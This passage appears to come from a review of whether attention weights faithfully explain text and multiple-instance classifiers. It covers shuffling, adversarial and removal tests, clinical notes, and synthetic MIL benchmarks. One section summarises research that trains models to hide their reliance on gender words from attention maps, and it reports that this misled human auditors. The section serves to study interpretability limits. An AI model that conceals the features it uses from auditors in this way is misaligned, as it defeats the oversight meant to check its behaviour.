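That shortcut works because ABMIL encodes each instance separately. Most of the text classifiers studied at the start of the dispute over attention in 2019 instead use a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a passage word by word in both directions and produces a vector at each position. Each vector can carry information from anywhere in the passage. An attention layer averages the vectors, and an output layer classifies the average. No simple formula gives the effect of deleting a word from the passage, so researchers changed the attention weights of trained models and recorded what happened to the predictions.

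### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital notes, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

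They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, gradient size and leave-one-out score, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs. On IMDB film reviews, attention had a mean τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, all the means were below 0.15. On average, the τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and either of them.

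Attention agreed much better with gradients and leave-one-out scores when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, as ABMIL does with patches. The mean τ with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. Part of that rise occurred because they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so in the simple model each word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out scores do not have this problem, and their agreement with attention was also about 0.375 higher than with the BiLSTM.

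Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text, keeping the word vectors fixed, and took the median change in the predicted probabilities. The change was often small, even when one word had held most of the attention. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

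They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", which would change the heatmap, but the output stayed at 0.01.

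The paper lists several reservations about these results. Gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so it falls when two measures rank irrelevant words differently, although this should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. The attention layer might also be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights on its own.

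### Hospital discharge notes

Two of the datasets came from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records. One task was to predict whether a discharge note carried the diagnostic code for diabetes, and the other was to predict whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. The notes averaged 1,858 tokens in the diabetes task and 2,188 in the anaemia task.

For diabetes, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.38 in positive notes and 0.47 in negative ones, and the mean τ between attention and leave-one-out scores was 0.38 and 0.44. For anaemia, all four means were between 0.42 and 0.44. The correlation was statistically significant in every note, but even a weak correlation is significant in a text of 2,000 words. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied the same tests to two collections of notes and also found only a modest correlation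 between attention and gradients in BiLSTM models.

Changing the weights affected the two classes of diabetes notes very differently. In positive notes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the adversarial search found only weights fairly close to the originals. In negative notes, the search found very different weights that left the prediction unchanged. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words indicate diabetes almost with certainty, so the prediction drops when the model no longer attends to them. A negative prediction rests on the absence of such words, and a heatmap can't mark words that aren't in the text. Jain and Wallace described the positive diabetes notes as an exception to their general finding, but the exception is important for medical readers because these models are often used to find a few decisive signs in a long record.

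### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked a narrower question in the same year. They tested only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that reach the attention layer, not whether it identifies the important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the output layer. Because that layer is linear, the change in each class's score before softmax follows the removal formula for ABMIL, applied to encoded vectors instead of patches.

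Their main model uses attention to average words into sentence vectors, then sentences into a document vector. They altered the sentence weights, usually ten or fewer per text. The data were questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and three sets of reviews with five or ten possible ratings. For each text they removed the largest weight, restored it, and then removed one at random. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each removal changed the predicted class.

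| Dataset | Only the largest weight | Only the random weight | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The largest weight was clearly a better guide than chance. When removing the random weight changed the output more, the two weights were usually close in size. But in at least 84 per cent of texts neither removal changed the class, and even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing it often had little more effect. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences of a question about sport may each show that it is about sport.

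Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero one after another until the predicted class changed. They compared four orders of removal: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. Some of their models had a single attention layer over all the words in a text, sometimes hundreds. For several combinations of model, dataset and order, at least half of the texts kept their predicted class until nearly all the weights had been removed.

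The attention order usually beat the random order but often did much worse than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

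The algebra suggests why. Let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, let $c$ be the predicted class, and let $s_{i,k}$ be the amount that vector $i$ adds to the score of class $k$ per unit of weight. The gradient with respect to the weight of vector $i$ is then

$$p_c\Bigl(s_{i,c} - \sum_k p_k\, s_{i,k}\Bigr).$$

The gradient is positive when the vector favours the predicted class and negative when it favours an alternative. The gradient order therefore starts with the evidence for the prediction. Attention has no sign, so the attention order also removes evidence against the prediction, which makes the predicted class harder to overturn. The result is good evidence against using attention as a list of reasons for a particular class, but weaker evidence against the claim that attention shows which vectors had a large influence in either direction.

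### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had treated each weight as a number they could set independently. They had shown that other weights could produce the same output, but not that any trained model would compute those weights.

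Another objection was that the search had too much freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces their 179 weighted vectors to one number, the probability of a positive review. Many sets of weights will give nearly the same number, and Jain and Wallace ran a separate search for every review. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation does not make the first one false, since people offer attention as *an* explanation, not the only one. They also pointed out that the earlier study had no baseline for how much attention normally varies between trained models.

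They proposed four tests on BiLSTM classifiers. One test trained the model with all attention weights fixed at equal values, to check whether the task needs attention. They measured performance by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. They dropped both datasets, because attention weights can hardly explain a model's predictions if it does as well without them. The fall was larger for anaemia, from 0.938 to 0.899, and largest for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. Many of the texts in the original dispute were therefore poor test cases, but the medical notes were among the better ones.

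To supply the missing baseline, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the model from eight random starting points. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights hardly changed. On negative diabetes notes they varied widely even without an adversary, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. This weakens the adversarial result, but a reader of the heatmaps would still see a different map after each training run. Haab and colleagues later measured this kind of variation in set models.

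Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested the weights from a trained BiLSTM by fixing them in a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the simpler model too. The table shows the simpler model's F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
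| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were better than the ones the simpler model learned on its own, so they are not arbitrary. But the BiLSTM computed them after processing the whole text, so the pattern of weights may itself contain some information about the answer.

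The last row comes from their fourth test, which answers their own main objection. They trained a complete new model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Its training loss for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b),$$

where $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$ are the predictions of the new and original models and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their weights. TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes is just the change in probability. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the weights move apart, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that.

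On IMDB, one such model reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the anaemia task, F1 was still 0.938 at a divergence of 0.576. Attention was harder to alter on the diabetes task without lowering F1, which was still 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 at 0.646, below the score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, though much less easy than the separate searches for each text had suggested.

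They also took the poor results in the table's last row as a sign that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations. That inference depends on what the weights are supposed to explain. The row shows that the adversarial weights are a poor guide to which words are informative in general. But the adversarial BiLSTM may have moved information between positions and then attended to the positions where that information ended up. In that case, its weights would be useless to a word-by-word model but would still correctly describe which vectors the BiLSTM used.

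### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, gave the adversary a practical motive. They asked whether a developer could train a model that relies on forbidden words, such as "he" and "she", while its attention map shows almost no weight on them. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal R = -\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal I} \alpha_i\Bigr).$$

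Here $\mathcal I$ is the set of forbidden words. The penalty is near zero when these words get little attention and rises steeply as their share of the attention approaches 1.

In one task, a model classified short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. In an ordinary BiLSTM, gender words made up 6.5 per cent of the text and received 50.3 per cent of the attention. With the penalty, their share of attention fell to 0.08 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent.

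A model without access to gender reached about 93 per cent accuracy on that task, so the task alone does not prove that the model still used gender. In a more conclusive second task, the researchers labelled biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. Without the pronouns, no model exceeded 72.6 per cent. The penalised BiLSTM gave the pronouns less than a millionth of a per cent of its attention and still classified every biography correctly. In a human study, the manipulated attention maps led participants to believe that a biased occupation model did not rely on gender.

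The models got around the penalty in several ways. In a BiLSTM, the recurrent connections carried the information to neighbouring words, which the model could attend to freely. When the researchers blocked the flow of information between words, models tended to make the forbidden words' vectors longer, which offset the small weights. This is a counterpart, learned in training, of the equal-behaviour construction, in which importance moves from the weights into the vectors. ABMIL also appears able to do this. A model that applied attention directly to separate word vectors cut the attention on pronouns from 99.2 to 0.8 per cent, while its accuracy fell only from 100 to 99.2 per cent.

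Reducing attention to the forbidden words sometimes lowered accuracy. In another task, each film review came with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden. Cutting the review's share of the attention to 8.7 per cent lowered the separate-word model's accuracy to 48.4 per cent, no better than guessing. These results show that low attention to a feature is not enough for an auditor to conclude that a model does not use it. They do not show that standard heatmaps conceal anything, because ordinary training does not penalise attention to chosen words.

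### Dependence on the task

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with a single text as input. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared such tasks with translation and tasks that involve two texts. They replaced the learned weights with equal, random or shuffled ones, either only after training or during training as well.

On IMDB reviews, the model's accuracy was 90.7 per cent. Making the attention weights equal after training lowered it by 6.3 percentage points, but using equal weights during training too lowered it by only 0.8 points. On SNLI, where the model judges whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 75.7 per cent. It fell by 42.9 points when the weights were made equal only after training, and by 41.8 points when they were equal during training too. Translation scores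 also dropped sharply.

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the weights depend on. With a single text, each weight depends on the word's own vector and a fixed learned vector, so the attention layer acts as a gate that lets some vectors through more than others. With two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other. They conclude that attention can explain predictions in two-text tasks but not in single-text tasks. Consistent with this contrast, Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling had changed the output more in question answering than in other tasks, and *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference.

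Neither half of their conclusion follows directly from the accuracy figures. In the SNLI model, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise's vectors, and the hypothesis affects the output only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore hides the hypothesis from the classifier, and accuracy fell to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among three answers would give. This proves that the attention layer is essential, but not that a premise word with twice the weight matters twice as much. Calling attention a gate doesn't make it uninformative either, because a weight near zero does limit a vector's influence.

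ABMIL belongs with the single-text models because it computes attention scores with the same kind of formula, which takes no second input. The positive diabetes notes show that attention can still matter in such a model when the answer depends on a few signs.

### Clinical time series and language models

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) applied Serrano and Smith's procedure to CVTA, a model that forecasts patients' next measurements, such as blood pressure or a laboratory value, which hospitals take at irregular times. For each variable, CVTA stores the latest value, the time since it was taken and the recent trend, and it uses attention to combine information across variables. On PhysioNet, a dataset with 37 variables, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest weights for each forecast to zero and rescaled the others. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417 from about 0.0023, to roughly 19 times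 its original value. Removing the three smallest weights changed the error by about −0.00001.

The increase in error varied widely between variables. The error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996 for blood oxygen saturation, but only from 0.0025 to 0.0036 for the liver enzyme ALT. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the attention weights are faithful.

The size of the weights accounts for much of the contrast, however. As with groups of instances in ABMIL, the shift in the average is proportional to $A/(1-A)$, where $A$ is the removed share of the attention. In one forecast of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the top three variables held 91 per cent of the attention, so this factor was about 10. For the three smallest weights it is close to zero. The least-attended variables evidently do not have vectors long enough to make up for their small weights, but the result barely tests whether attention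 ranks the influential variables correctly. A comparison with random or gradient rankings, as in Serrano and Smith's study, would have tested that better.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help text-generating language models keep track of earlier words. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens before each softmax, in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

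The models' use of context hardly improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points over short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points over longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that figure comes from two runs. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, so the intervention may have shifted too little attention over longer distances to matter.

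Inserting new commas at clause boundaries, by contrast, harmed predictions less than inserting random words, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B it improved the rank of the correct word. The researchers infer that these tokens help through the information the model computes at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive. They also argue that a faster decline of attention with distance does not predict worse retrieval of facts, but in their clearest comparison the model with the faster decline, LLaMA-3.2-1B, retrieved the right name less often at a distance of 80 tokens than OPT-1.3B did (58.5 per cent of trials against 84 per cent).

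### Removing a weight and removing an input

Setting an attention weight to zero blocks one route from an input to the output. If the prediction changes, the model was using information from that route. If the prediction does not change, the input may still matter, because its information can reach the output by another route.

Suppose a sentiment model receives the input "not good". Its encoder mixes information from the two words, so the vector at "good" scores −3, although "good" alone would score +3. The vector at "not" scores −1. With weights of 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on "not", the output is −2.8. Setting the weight on "not" to zero and rescaling gives −3, which suggests that "not" hardly matters. Deleting "not" from the input and rerunning the model gives +3.

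The opposite error is also possible. A BiLSTM may store a summary of the sentence in the vector at the full stop, so removing the attention weight on that vector could reverse the prediction. Yet deleting the full stop from the text might not change the prediction, because the summary could form at the last word instead.

Serrano and Smith found signs of such mixing when they varied the encoder. Models with a recurrent encoder, which can spread information across the whole text, kept their predictions until a large share of the weights had been removed. Predictions changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when it did no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

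CVTA has a different bypass. It adds the output of its attention layers to the latest measured value, so that value reaches the forecast directly. In one case, a patient's last lactate reading was 16.96 and the model forecast 21.33, so attention contributed only 4.37. Setting the attention weight on lactate to zero would leave the 16.96 in place, so the test cannot measure how much the forecast depends on that reading.

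A weight also does not show what a vector contains. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases in which a language model is told not to use a certain word and either obeys or fails. Where the model was already very likely to use the word, it gave the forbidden word an average attention of 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. These values are almost identical, so the difference in outcome came from elsewhere in the computation.

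In standard ABMIL, setting a patch's weight to zero and rescaling the others has exactly the same effect as deleting the patch. The two effects differ in models that let patches exchange information before pooling, for example through self-attention layers. Testing whether such a model's prediction depends on a patch requires deleting the patch and rerunning the whole model.

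## Synthetic sets whose important members are known

Tests that alter weights or delete inputs compare attention with the model's behaviour. They cannot show whether attention falls on the instances that determine the true label, because in most real data those instances are unknown. Haab and colleagues avoided this problem by building synthetic bags and choosing which instances would determine each label. They withheld this information during training, then used it to grade the attention weights.

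### Three labelling rules

The bags contain instances from up to three populations, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Under the MIL rule, a bag is positive if it contains any instance from population 1, just as a tissue sample is cancerous if any of its cells are. Population 2 plays no part in this task.

Under the AND rule, a bag is positive only if it contains both population 1 and population 2. Haab and colleagues compare this to a tumour in which two communities of cancer cells support each other's growth, so patients with both do worse. Under the XOR rule, a bag is positive if it contains population 1 or population 2 but not both. This is like a tumour whose two cell communities weaken each other, for example because the tumour responds better to a drug when both are present. Population 0 never affects the label and stands for healthy or otherwise uninformative cells.

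Haab and colleagues applied each rule to three kinds of data, which gave them nine tasks.

| Data | Population 0 | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Centred on (0, 0, 0, 0) | Centred on (1, 1, 1, 1) | Centred on (−1, 1, 1, 1) |
| MNIST | All other digits | The digit 3 | The digit 9 |
| CyTOF | Luminal cells | Basal cells, cluster B2 | Basal cells, cluster B1 |

A Gaussian instance is a list of four random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 around its population's centre. MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each CyTOF instance is a set of measurements of 27 proteins from a real breast tumour cell, and only the grouping of these cells into bags is artificial. Basal cells are a sign of more dangerous tumours, and cluster B2 is strongly associated with triple-negative breast cancer.

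Every bag has 250 instances. In a positive MIL bag, about half belong to population 1. In a positive AND bag, about 40 per cent belong to population 0 and 30 per cent to each of the others. Haab and colleagues say other proportions gave similar results, except when the bags were very small or one population was extremely rare.

### Grading the attention weights

Haab and colleagues graded each of their ABMIL networks by how well its attention weights detected important instances. They measured this with the importance AUC (IAUC), the probability that a randomly chosen important instance gets a higher attention weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. An IAUC of 1 means the weights separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, unimportant instances tend to get the higher weights. The IAUC depends only on the order of the weights, so it needs no cut-off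 for what counts as a high weight.

For the MIL tasks, the important instances are the positive ones. Haab and colleagues acknowledge that the AND and XOR tasks have no standard definition of importance. They counted populations 1 and 2 as important and population 0 as unimportant.

Haab and colleagues chose models by accuracy, as a researcher would have to do with real data, where the instance labels are unknown. For each task they tried at least several hundred configurations, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number and size of the layers. They kept the five with the highest validation accuracy and trained each one 100 times from different random seeds. They graded the resulting 4,500 models on positive test bags and called a configuration "bad" if at least 10 per cent of its runs had an IAUC below 0.65.

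### Accurate models with poor attention

The table shows the results for each task. Each correlation is a rank correlation between validation accuracy and IAUC over the 100 runs of a configuration. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest IAUC among the most accurate tenth of a configuration's runs, for the configuration where that difference was largest.

| Data | Rule | Mean IAUC | Bad configurations (of 5) | Correlation with accuracy | Largest IAUC gap |
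|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | MIL | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | MIL | 0.80 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| MNIST | AND | 0.69 | 2 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| MNIST | XOR | 0.84 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| CyTOF | MIL | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| CyTOF | AND | 0.75 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| CyTOF | XOR | 0.77 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

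Attention was better than chance on average in every task. But 22 of the 45 configurations were bad, including 20 of the 30 for AND and XOR, even though all 45 had been among the most accurate for their task. Haab and colleagues call the individual cases silent failures because the model classifies bags accurately even though its attention does not pick out the important instances.

Haab and colleagues also plotted each model's attention over all the instances, and the plots differed between good and bad models. A good model gave nearly constant attention to the unimportant instances, and more attention to positive instances the further they were from the class boundary. A bad model gave almost uniform attention to all but a small minority of instances, which were not necessarily positive.

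In seven of the nine tasks, accuracy and IAUC were almost uncorrelated. In one of these, the Gaussian MIL task, every model reached 100 per cent accuracy on the validation data, so accuracy could not distinguish good attention from bad. (Haab and colleagues recorded the correlation as 0 in such cases.) The exceptions were the Gaussian AND and XOR tasks, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.65. Discarding the less accurate runs in those two tasks would remove some of the poor attention maps, but not all of them. Among the most accurate runs of one Gaussian AND configuration, IAUC still varied by 0.69.

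IAUC cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 0.83 means that the lowest run scored 0.17 or less. In that run, a randomly chosen unimportant digit had at least an 83 per cent chance of getting more attention than an important one. Six of the nine tasks have a gap above 0.5, so in each of them at least one highly accurate model tended to give unimportant members more attention than important ones.

Inverted attention doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on these bags. Suppose a model gives every 3 half as much weight as any other digit. The 3s still make up a third of the weighted average in a positive MIL bag, where half the digits are 3s, and none of it in a negative bag, so the classifier can easily tell the two apart.

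An inverted order may also come from very small differences, because IAUC ignores how far apart the weights are. If a model gives every unimportant instance a weight of 0.0041 and every important one 0.0039, its IAUC is 0. Its attention is close to uniform, but a heatmap that rescales the smallest weight to 0 and the largest to 1 would show a strong and misleading contrast.

### Averaging the attention of several models

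Since most runs had reasonable attention, Haab and colleagues tested whether combining models would compensate for the poor ones. They gave the same bag to 20 models and averaged the weights for each instance. The averages still sum to 1, so they form a valid attention map. The 20 models either shared one configuration and differed only in their random seeds, or came from several of the best configurations. The table gives the percentage of single models and of ensembles with poor attention, meaning an IAUC of about 0.65 or less.

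| Rule | Data | Single model | 20 models, one configuration | 20 models, mixed configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL | Gaussian | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| MIL | MNIST | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIL | CyTOF | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AND | Gaussian | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
| AND | MNIST | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| AND | CyTOF | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XOR | Gaussian | 42.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XOR | MNIST | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
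| XOR | CyTOF | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mixed ensembles eliminated the failures in seven tasks. They reduced the failure rate from 69.3 to 15.3 per cent on Gaussian AND, and from 12.3 to 6.0 per cent on MNIST AND. Ensembles of a single configuration were less dependable than their averages suggest, because they failed badly for some configurations. Haab and colleagues saw no such failures with mixed ensembles.

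Averaging attention weights across models works when the models make different mistakes that cancel out. If most of the models share a mistake, the average keeps it. The average also gives more influence to models with very uneven weights. Suppose 19 models give each of 250 instances a weight of 0.004, while the twentieth gives one unimportant instance a weight of 0.5. That instance's average weight is about 0.029, more than seven times that of any other.

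Haab and colleagues suspect that the remaining failures occur because the models differ in which instances they rank as important. They propose replacing the average with a vote, in which an instance counts as important only if a clear majority of models rank it that way. In the example above, the unimportant instance would get only one vote out of 20. They did not test the idea. A vote would need a cut-off for each model's weights, and it could not correct a mistake that most of the models share.

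An attention map averaged over an ensemble may help a biologist who wants to know which cells distinguish two kinds of tumour. It is less useful to a doctor checking why one model called a slide cancerous, because the average attention of 19 other models does not show what that model used. Averaging attention is more appropriate if the hospital also averages the models' predictions.

### How much these tasks need attention

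Part of the shortfall in IAUC comes from the data. In the Gaussian MIL task, the centres of the two populations are a distance of 2 apart, and each population has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They overlap, so some positive instances look exactly like typical negative ones. The highest AUC that any classifier of single instances can achieve on such data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.92,$$

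where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean IAUC of 0.75 is therefore closer to the best possible result than it first appears, and the cut-off of 0.65 is stricter for Gaussian data than for digits, which are much easier to tell apart. Overlap does not explain the mean of 0.59 on Gaussian AND. Simply adding up the last three numbers of each instance would separate population 0 from the other two with an AUC of 0.89.

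A more serious concern is that the models may not have needed attention at all. Measured along the line between the two centres, the plain average of a Gaussian MIL bag is close to 0 for a negative bag and close to 1 for a positive bag, half of whose instances come from a population centred 2 units away. With 250 instances per bag, the standard deviation of these averages is less than 0.1, so a simple threshold would classify nearly every bag correctly. Training would then put little pressure on the attention weights to move in any particular direction. This is an inference from the design, since Haab and colleagues did not report results for a model with equal weights, but it fits the perfect accuracy of their Gaussian MIL models and the nearly uniform attention of the bad ones.

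Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, observed this kind of failure directly in a related problem outside MIL. Each input had nine segments, exactly one of which determined the class. Their model scored the segments, averaged them using softmax weights, and classified the average. They counted how often the decisive segment had the highest weight, which would happen 11 per cent of the time by chance.

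In one experiment, the classifier was flexible enough to recognise the class from an almost equal average of all nine segments, and it learned to do so before the attention learned to find the decisive segment. In another, the attention ranked one of the three classes below the background. The classifier learned to recognise the resulting mixture, so the model was 100 per cent accurate although its attention was right only about 67 per cent of the time. A model with correct attention and perfect accuracy was possible in both experiments, but training did not produce one. In a third, the attention layer was too simple to separate the decisive segments from the background, and the classifier again made up for this.

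Pandey and colleagues found smaller failures with photographs, where each input combined one picture of a car, plane or bird with eight pictures of other things. The standard model was 95.0 per cent accurate, and its attention selected the right picture 79.8 per cent of the time. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero, raised accuracy only to 95.8 per cent but correct selection to 91.4 per cent. Comparing the two models by accuracy would therefore reveal little of the difference in their attention.

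Plain averages can also be competitive on medical data. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) treated brain scans as bags of two-dimensional slices. On six tasks using datasets of 662 to 2,294 scans, a plain average had a higher AUC than ABMIL in five, although the differences were within the variation between data splits. They suggest that averaging works well when the signs of a disease extend over many slices, as in Alzheimer's disease, and less well when they are confined to a small area. With 10,000 scans, ABMIL was better than a plain average at detecting white matter disease, with an AUC of 0.713 against 0.689.

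Harvey and colleagues also built an artificial task in which 12 neighbouring instances of each positive bag differed slightly from the rest. No single instance was enough to identify a positive bag, so a model had to combine weak evidence from several. Even with 10,000 training bags, two attention models designed to combine information across instances barely outperformed the plain average. Their AUCs stayed at least 0.04 below that of the best possible classifier, so the attention layers had not made full use of the important instances.

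The bags used by Haab and colleagues resemble a disease with widespread signs. In a lymph node slide with one small deposit of tumour, by contrast, a plain average over 40,000 patches would almost erase the deposit. Training on such slides should therefore favour selective attention more strongly, and silent failures could be rarer. But so small a deposit also provides a weaker training signal, and Haab and colleagues say their results change when the important population is extremely rare. Their failure rates therefore can't be assumed to hold in pathology.

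### Important to the label or important to the model

IAUC compares attention with the rule that generated the labels. Haab and colleagues did not delete instances to find out which ones their models used, so a low IAUC does not prove that the attention misrepresents the model.

A model can correctly classify a positive bag containing 125 images of the digit 3 by recognising only some of them. If it detects 25 boldly written 3s, gives them high attention, and treats the other 100 like background, its IAUC is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Haab and colleagues would count this as a failure, even though the attention map would accurately show which digits the model had detected.

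In the AND task, a model may have to use the instances that IAUC counts as unimportant. For example, an ABMIL model with a linear classifier and equal attention weights could give each instance of populations 1 and 2 a prediction score of 1, and each instance of population 0 a score of −1. It would correctly classify a bag with 100, 75 and 75 instances of populations 0, 1 and 2 as positive, because the output is $(150-100)/250 = 0.2$. It would also correctly classify a bag with 143 instances of population 0 and 107 of population 1 as negative, because the output is $(107-143)/250 = -0.14$.

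In the first bag, removing one instance of population 0 raises the output by 0.0048, while removing one instance of population 1 or 2 lowers it by 0.0032. Population 0, the supposedly irrelevant background, has the larger effect. Any model with a linear classifier has to count the background against the positive class, even though its presence never changes the true label. Adding population 2 to a bag that already contains populations 0 and 1 must turn a negative output positive, so population 2 needs positive scores. The same reasoning applies to population 1. Only population 0 can then make the output negative when population 1 or 2 is missing.

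Some of Haab and colleagues' configurations had more complex classifiers, which could solve the task in other ways, but the example may help explain why attention scored lowest on AND. It also shows that IAUC can drop for a reason unrelated to importance. If a model's attention ranked population 1 highest, population 0 in the middle and population 2 lowest, it would separate all three populations perfectly, yet its IAUC on AND bags would be exactly 0.5, the same as for random weights.

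Because of these limitations, what a silent failure means depends on why someone is using the attention map. For a researcher looking for the cells behind a disease, a low IAUC is a failure however the model made its prediction, because the map highlights the wrong cells. Haab and colleagues warned that such a researcher could build hypotheses on meaningless patterns and waste money testing them. They advise still using attention but checking its findings independently. For someone auditing a model, a low score is inconclusive without a removal test.

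### Evidence for and against a class

In the AND example, some instances support a positive label and others count against it. Attention weights cannot make this distinction, and Early and colleagues designed a test for it. The distinction hardly matters in the classical MIL task, because every important instance supports the positive class, but it becomes important when a bag can contain evidence for several classes.

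The 4-MNIST-Bags test uses bags of about 30 handwritten digits. Bags with an 8 but no 9 belong to class 1, bags with a 9 but no 8 to class 2, bags with both digits to class 3, and all other bags to class 0. An 8 therefore supports classes 1 and 3 and counts against classes 0 and 2. In one bag with an 8 and a 9, attention highlighted both digits but could not show that the 8 was evidence against class 2 or that the 9 was evidence against class 1.

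Early and colleagues proposed a removal method, MILLI, that can make this distinction. It runs the model on random subsets of the bag, 150 in this test, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which instances are present. Each instance's coefficient is its importance for a given class and can be negative. The method resembles LIME, but it uses the single-instance scores to include some instances more often and to give some subsets more weight in the fit.

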